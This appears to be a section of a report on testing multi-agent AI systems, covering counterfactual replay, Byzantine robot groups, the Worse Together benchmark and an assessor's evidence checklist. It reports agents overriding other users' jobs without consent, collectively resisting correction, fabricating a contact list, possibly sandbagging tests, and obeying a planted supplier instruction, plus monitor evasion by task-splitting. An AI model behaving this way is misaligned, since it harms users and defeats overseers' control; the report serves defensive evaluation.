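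Some low scores may understate what models can do, because a failure can have more than one reasonable explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this argument about benchmarks that accept only one answer for each failure. If a mail agent copies a supplier's planted instruction and the purchasing agent obeys it, correcting either agent would prevent the failure. Under the usual definition, the mail agent is at fault because it acted first, but limiting the purchasing agent's permissions may be the better fix.

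### Testing a cause by replay

An investigator who only reads the record can mistake a coincidence for a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the investigator should instead restore the system to an earlier moment, change only the suspected cause and let the agents continue.

The depot could restore its agents to the moment before the purchasing agent read the mail agent's summary, then run them 20 times with the planted sentence and 20 times without it. If the purchasing agent cancelled the order in 18 of the runs with the sentence and one of the runs without it, the sentence would almost certainly be a cause. A single pair of runs would be much weaker evidence, because a language model can act differently each time.

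The investigator could also keep the sentence and change only its apparent source, for instance from the mail agent to an outside email. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected false claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims appeared to come from someone else than when identical claims appeared in the models' own reasoning.

The replay has to start before the purchasing system cancels the order. If it starts later, removing the sentence from the agent's history creates a situation that could never have arisen, with a cancelled order and no instruction to cancel it.

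A restored copy may also behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulation where a fixed program replaced the language model and tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each of 24 saved states five times. The five copies of a state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies differed because the saved files left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

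Comparing copies only with each other would have missed this problem, and so would checking the final result, which never changed. An investigator should therefore replay the unchanged history and compare the replay with what happened before drawing conclusions. An exact match may be impossible for models that run on another company's servers, in which case the investigator has to compare how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

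### The cost of isolating the wrong agent

Cloudflare's outage included a case of mistaken isolation. On the older version of its routing software, the faulty file gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked them as bots, instead of causing a crash. Websites that blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real people.

In a voting group, removing an honest agent also increases the share of bad ones. Fewer than a third of the group may be Byzantine, so a group of seven can tolerate two Byzantine agents. The table shows what happens to a group of seven with two Byzantine agents when staff expel one or two members.

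| Expelled | Agents left | Byzantine agents left | Byzantine agents tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Two Byzantine | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| One of each | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One honest | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Two honest | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If staff mistakenly expel even one honest agent from the group of seven, six remain, two of them Byzantine, which exceeds the limit. The group could tolerate the attack before staff intervened, but afterwards the attack could prevent agreement. In the best result for Who&When, the tool still identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases, so nobody should let such a tool expel agents automatically.

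Expelling robots from the depot's loop also removes their links. Any two robots on the loop share a neighbour, so removing two leaves some robot with only two neighbours. The connectivity then falls to 2, which is too low to tolerate even one Byzantine robot. This happens even if staff remove the right two, unless the remaining robots close up and form new links.

It may be safer to wait before isolating a suspect robot. Gil and colleagues define security as the ability to detect or prevent an attack and resilience as the ability to overcome one, and they note that a group can sometimes be resilient without identifying the attacker. If the depot's agreement rule already tolerates two bad robots and staff suspect only one, they have time to test their explanation. They have less time if the suspect can do harm by itself, for example by driving into someone.

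Staff can also replace a suspect instead of removing it. If they mistakenly swap an honest robot for an honest spare, the group still has seven members and at most two Byzantine ones. The spare shouldn't have the same passwords or software flaw as the suspect, or an intruder may take it over too.

An attacker may try to get honest robots expelled. If two accusations are enough to expel a robot, two Byzantine robots can remove the others one by one. If at most f robots are Byzantine, staff should require accusations from at least f + 1 different robots, which guarantees that at least one accuser is honest. That accuser can still be wrong, especially if it relies on the same faulty sensor or map as the others.

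### Suspicion and trust

The two Anthropic experiments described earlier, one with a lying scout and one with facts divided among a group, show why making agents trust each other less isn't enough to protect them.

In the scout experiment, nobody told the agent that any scout might lie, but the scouts' reports overlapped enough for it to notice contradictions. Anthropic compared the agents with two simple rules, one that averaged all the reports and one that ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. The newer models came closer to the performance of an agent that knew who was lying.

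In the other experiment, each group instead had to trust a member who knew something the rest didn't. Apart from those running Mythos 5, most groups failed. Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, in which people either don't mention what only they know or don't insist on it once the others seem to agree.

A simple rule against liars can make this second problem worse. If the depot accepts a report only when two robots confirm it, a single lying robot can't invent an obstacle. But the depot will also discard a true warning of a blocked aisle if only one robot reports it, as happened with the trimming filter.

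The depot can do better by considering what each robot could observe. If two other robots have just driven through the aisle and found it clear, their reports are evidence against the warning. If they have never been there, their disagreement is weak evidence. Staff should suspect an agent for false reports about things that others have checked, not merely for disagreeing with the majority.

Anthropic points out that human institutions make similar distinctions. Courts give less weight to witnesses who stand to gain from their testimony, but protect a lone witness. People also remember who has been unreliable, whereas agents often start without a reputation. A record of each agent's past reports would help, though an agent that someone has just hijacked would still have its good reputation.

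Security measures can reduce cooperation even when they work. In simulations by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), defences that made agents less likely to pass on or obey malicious instructions also tended to make them worse at working together. They call this loss of cooperation the "multi-agent security tax". Schroeder de Witt and colleagues include such trade-offs between security, performance and coordination in their definition of multi-agent security.

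The group bears this loss in every period, while attacks may be rare. If a defence reduces the depot's output by 2% and 1 period in 1,000 contains an attack, the depot loses 20 periods' worth of output for every attack. The defence is worthwhile only if each attack would otherwise reduce output by more than that, and this threshold is higher if the defence stops only some attacks.

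## Testing a system before relying on it

A depot can only judge how much an attack or a defence reduces its agents' performance if it knows how well they perform without either. Testing therefore starts with a group of only honest agents and then adds one difficulty at a time.

### A test plan in five steps

1. **Run the honest group.** Engineers give the complete group its normal tasks and record how often it succeeds, how long it takes and how it fails. They do this with the defences on and again with them off, because a defence can itself stop honest agents from agreeing.

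2. **Add agents.** They test every size up to the largest the depot might run, and a few sizes beyond. Some failures appear suddenly, as when an eleventh robot makes a stable group diverge.

3. **Delay messages and remove agents.** They lengthen the delay until the group fails, which shows how much margin it has. They also switch off an agent halfway through a task and bring it back later.

4. **Add bad agents, up to f and beyond.** Up to f, the group should keep its guarantee. Beyond f, it should stop safely. A hijacked robot does harm by lying and also by no longer doing its own job, so engineers should run the same test with a silent robot in its place to separate the two effects.

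5. **Combine faults with attacks.** A group may survive a lost member and survive a liar, but not both at once.

Suppose the depot skips the first step and finds that a group with one hijacked agent reaches agreement in 60 of 100 runs. If the honest group would have agreed in 95, the attack is a serious problem. If it would have agreed in 62, the attack did little and the depot should repair the way its agents coordinate. Even the gap of two may be due to chance, which can produce a gap of more than ten with 100 runs of each kind.

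Testing with more than f malicious agents, beyond the proven limit, also helps check whether the simulated attacker is strong enough. Some attacker can always prevent agreement past that limit, so if the group still passes, as in Anand and Pappas's experiment, the simulated attacker is probably too weak.

The depot's loop shows why the last step matters. With a trimming filter set to f = 1, the loop tolerates one Byzantine robot if all seven are present. If all the robots are honest and one leaves to charge, the other six still agree. But both faults together can prevent agreement. Suppose robot 7 is charging, robot 3 is Byzantine, robots 1 and 2 drive at 1 m/s, and robots 4, 5 and 6 drive at 2 m/s. Using individually addressed messages, robot 3 reports 1 m/s to robots 1 and 2 and 2 m/s to robots 4 and 5. Each honest robot then receives at most one speed that differs from its own, and its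 filter discards that speed, so the two groups never agree.

Engineers could easily miss this because, if robot 3 broadcast 100 m/s to everyone, the other five would still agree and the combined test would pass.

### An honest baseline for language-model teams

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, carried out the first two steps for agents that act for different people. They compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had an agent of their own. Nobody had compromised any of the agents. The users' requests conflicted only because they all drew on something limited, and each request was easy enough for one current model to handle. The 77 scenarios fall into four environments:

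- **Token budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In one scenario, four users need 288 million tokens and have 100 million.
- **Merge queue.** Four programmers each want a correction added to shared software before a deadline, but there isn't time to test them all.
- **Clinic.** Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine patient and find that patient a new appointment.
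- **Personal assistant.** Groups of 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

The benchmark MAMUBench contains 74 of these scenarios, but not the merge queue. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 first, then Claude Sonnet 5. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients booked in time whose displaced patient also got a new appointment. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable value.

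| | One agent for all | One agent per user | One agent per user, with an effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% | Better than one agent for all with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Merge queue | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% | 97% / 97% |
| Clinic | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% | 95% / 92% |

In the personal assistant environment, the single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

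Larger teams had another problem with the token budget, because many agents never acted. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Still, a depot that tested only four agents would have had little warning of the drop.

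Messages between agents helped in some environments but not others. Without them, the token-budget teams scored only 7% and 2%. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81%, against 69.5% with them in matching runs), though they could still read shared patient notes.

Spreading information over several calls also hurt the teams much more than the single agent. When each clinic patient explained everything in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams succeeded in 92.8% of cases, close to the single agent's 96.8%. When the same kind of information came in over several calls, the teams' success rate fell to 56.9%, while the single agent's fell only to 92.6%. A test with only one call per patient would have missed most of this gap.

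### Which fixes worked, and how the tests showed it

For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved on the leaderless team, and the best ones had instructions to rank jobs by value. In the merge queue, the teams reached 97% when all agents knew the priority order and the lead dropped the last request at the start. That figure comes from only five runs per scenario.

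The clinic needed a different remedy. For 57% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book when facts arrived in pieces, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact by its last action, so more messages wouldn't have helped. It helped to tell agents clearly to book a visit the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call.

In the personal assistant teams, the problem was with messages. The special request had almost always been sent to the agent responsible for ordering, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with several changes, and also reran them unchanged.

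| Change | Failed Opus 5 runs that now succeeded | Failed Sonnet 5 runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody may order with messages unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Adding the lead to failed Opus 5 runs worked about as well as rerunning them unchanged. Without the unchanged reruns, the lead would have appeared to rescue nearly half of those runs.

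A team can also score well while behaving badly. In token-budget teams running GPT or Qwen models, agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an assessor who looked only at the score might have preferred the teams that interfered.

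Claude models judged whether agents had consent, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check those judgements against people's. They also had to discard many runs because of errors at the model providers, including 121 of the 200 four-user runs for one version of the lead with Sonnet 5. The results for that model's fixes are therefore less certain than they would be if all the planned runs had been usable.

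None of the tests included a hostile member, and some of the fixes could help an attacker. An attacker could stop a group from ordering by sending messages faster than the others read them. A caller with a false story could exploit the instruction to act on what relatives say. Engineers should therefore repeat their attack tests each time they improve the honest group.

### Why tests of single agents don't certify a group

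Developers usually publish a model's test results in a document called a system card. As of 26 August 2026, Anderson had found very few tests of agents in groups in these cards. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 had some basic ones, and the only other example was Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation of competing vending-machine businesses.

A group can lack a safety property that all its members have. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents which individually accept correction can resist it collectively. For example, every agent in a depot might stop when told to, but also restart any task that another agent has dropped. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who showed that a monitor reading one agent's record at a time misses a harmful task that someone has split into innocent-looking parts.

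Anthropic compared single agents with what it calls AI organisations, in which agents with different roles work towards a common goal. It built two, a consultancy and a software team. Their solutions were more effective but less ethical than those of a single agent, so a buyer couldn't infer how a group would behave from a test of one agent.

Some group failures also take days to develop. Reid and colleagues describe one from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it didn't exist. A question-and-answer test might have caught o3 making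 up a fact, but it wouldn't have shown that other agents would come to believe it because of an empty file.

Combining different models gives limited protection. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The AI Village also had a mixture of models.

Groups of agents don't always behave worse or achieve more than their members. According to Anderson, Anthropic found that swarms discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents did with the same amount of computing. Engineers have to measure the group itself because they can't reliably predict how it will behave or perform from its members' results.

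Cost is one obstacle to testing. Running MAMUBench's 74 scenarios once with Opus 5 teams means processing about 3.4 billion tokens. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts which research would most reduce severe harm from AI, then recommended that funders pay for shared multi-agent testing facilities. Only a few experts rated each topic, so the survey's ranking of topics is a rough guide.

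### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical guarantee is the only evidence that covers every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has thought of, but it holds only under its assumptions. A proof for one Byzantine robot on the seven-robot loop does not apply to the loop with a robot missing. With language models, the proof may cover only the filter in front of the model, not what the model does with the filtered messages.

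Simulation lets engineers cause crashes and break-ins safely and repeat them. If 300 independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. But that figure doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose the rare conditions that make the group fail. The simulated conditions may also be unrealistic. Reid and colleagues warn of a wide gap between the simplified simulations in current use and what happens after deployment, when agents adapt to each other and the group's members change.

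A live exercise includes the real radios, passwords and staff, so it can reveal problems that few simulations would, such as a supervisor who approves everything after the two-hundredth request. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the decisions that staff have to approve, then comparing how many errors the staff catch at their normal workload with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. Live exercises are expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers can run only a few, and rare failures may not occur in any of them.

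Incident records show that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and often how it unfolded, but they rarely show how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar groups of agents ran without trouble. Reid and colleagues add that public databases mostly contain dramatic failures that were already known. Companies have reasons not to disclose the smaller failures they catch themselves, though these would often be more useful to other operators.

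Except for the guarantee, all of these results depend on how good the attacker was. A group that survives agents broadcasting extreme values may still fail against agents that know its filter, send each neighbour different information, or wait until a robot is charging. Passing such a test helps rule out the simplest attacks, but it doesn't establish that the group tolerates f bad agents.

Outside agents pose a related problem. A test can prove that an agent has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the agent may hold back. Reid and colleagues describe a partial check in which engineers vary only what they tell an agent about its situation, for example that nobody is monitoring it, and see whether it behaves differently.

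### When other organisations own some of the agents

The depot can't run all these tests alone if a supplier's agents take part. Reid and colleagues' framework, which Australia's industry department published on 10 August 2026, sets out what each party can test, depending on who governs the agents. The framework isn't binding, and each organisation chooses among the measures according to its own risks.

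| Who governs the agents | Tests the framework suggests | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Start with few agents and few permitted actions, then add more. Inject missing agents, corrupted outputs, late replies and contradictory results | No established method for testing a whole group |
| Several, under shared rules | Joint tests and joint mock attacks in a shared environment, which the agreement makes compulsory | No member can inspect or copy the others' agents |
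| No common authority | Testers act as a hostile outside agent, or take the place of the depot's own model and try to escape its restrictions | Unknown agents, and conditions that keep changing |

Joint tests can find mistakes that each side's own tests would miss. In one of the framework's examples, a buyer's agent sends a form with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Both agents work as designed, and the form passes every automatic check.

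If a supplier refuses to take part, the depot can build stand-ins for its agents, perhaps from copies of the depot's own. Reid and colleagues consider this less reliable because the results depend on guesses about how the real agents work. They also warn organisations against assuming that they control every agent in a system. For example, a customer-service system becomes shared when a customer sends an AI assistant to use it.

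Tests go out of date as well. A booking agent that passed its tests alongside a handful of other agents may, six months later, be competing with dozens for the same places. The framework recommends updating the test conditions regularly and comparing each agent's behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

The framework refers readers to other guidance on the risks of individual agents, including Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. An organisation that follows this guidance still has to test how its agents behave together.

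### Evidence an assessor should ask for

1. **A map of the tested system.** It should include every agent, link, shared file and permission, with software versions, and any outside agents that customers or suppliers might connect.

2. **The honest baseline.** The assessor needs the success rate, the number of runs, and the number of discarded runs with the reasons.

3. **Results by group size.** These should reach at least the largest group the operator plans to run.

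4. **The margin for delay and loss.** The operator should know how late messages can be, and how many agents can disappear, before the group fails.

5. **The assumptions behind any guarantee.** Each one needs a measurement or a reason, and a named person who checks that it still holds.

6. **A description of the test attacker.** It should state what the attacker knew and could send, whether it knew the defences, and at least one setting in which it succeeded.

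7. **Tests of faults and attacks together.** The operator should explain how it chose the combinations, starting with those an attacker could cause or wait for.

8. **A record of conduct as well as scores.** Agents may reach a good result by overriding each other, leaking data or making things up. If a model judged their conduct, people should have checked a sample.

9. **Unchanged reruns for every fix.** Without them, luck can look like improvement. The operator should also have repeated the attack tests after each fix.

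10. **A live test of the people in charge.** It should show how many planted errors they caught at their normal workload, and how long they took to stop every agent, including agents that other agents had started.

11. **Incidents and near misses.** The list should say how long the system had been running, and include failures that staff caught before they did any harm.

12. **The events that trigger a new test.** A new model, member, tool or permission should be among them, along with a date by which the operator will test again even if nothing has changed.
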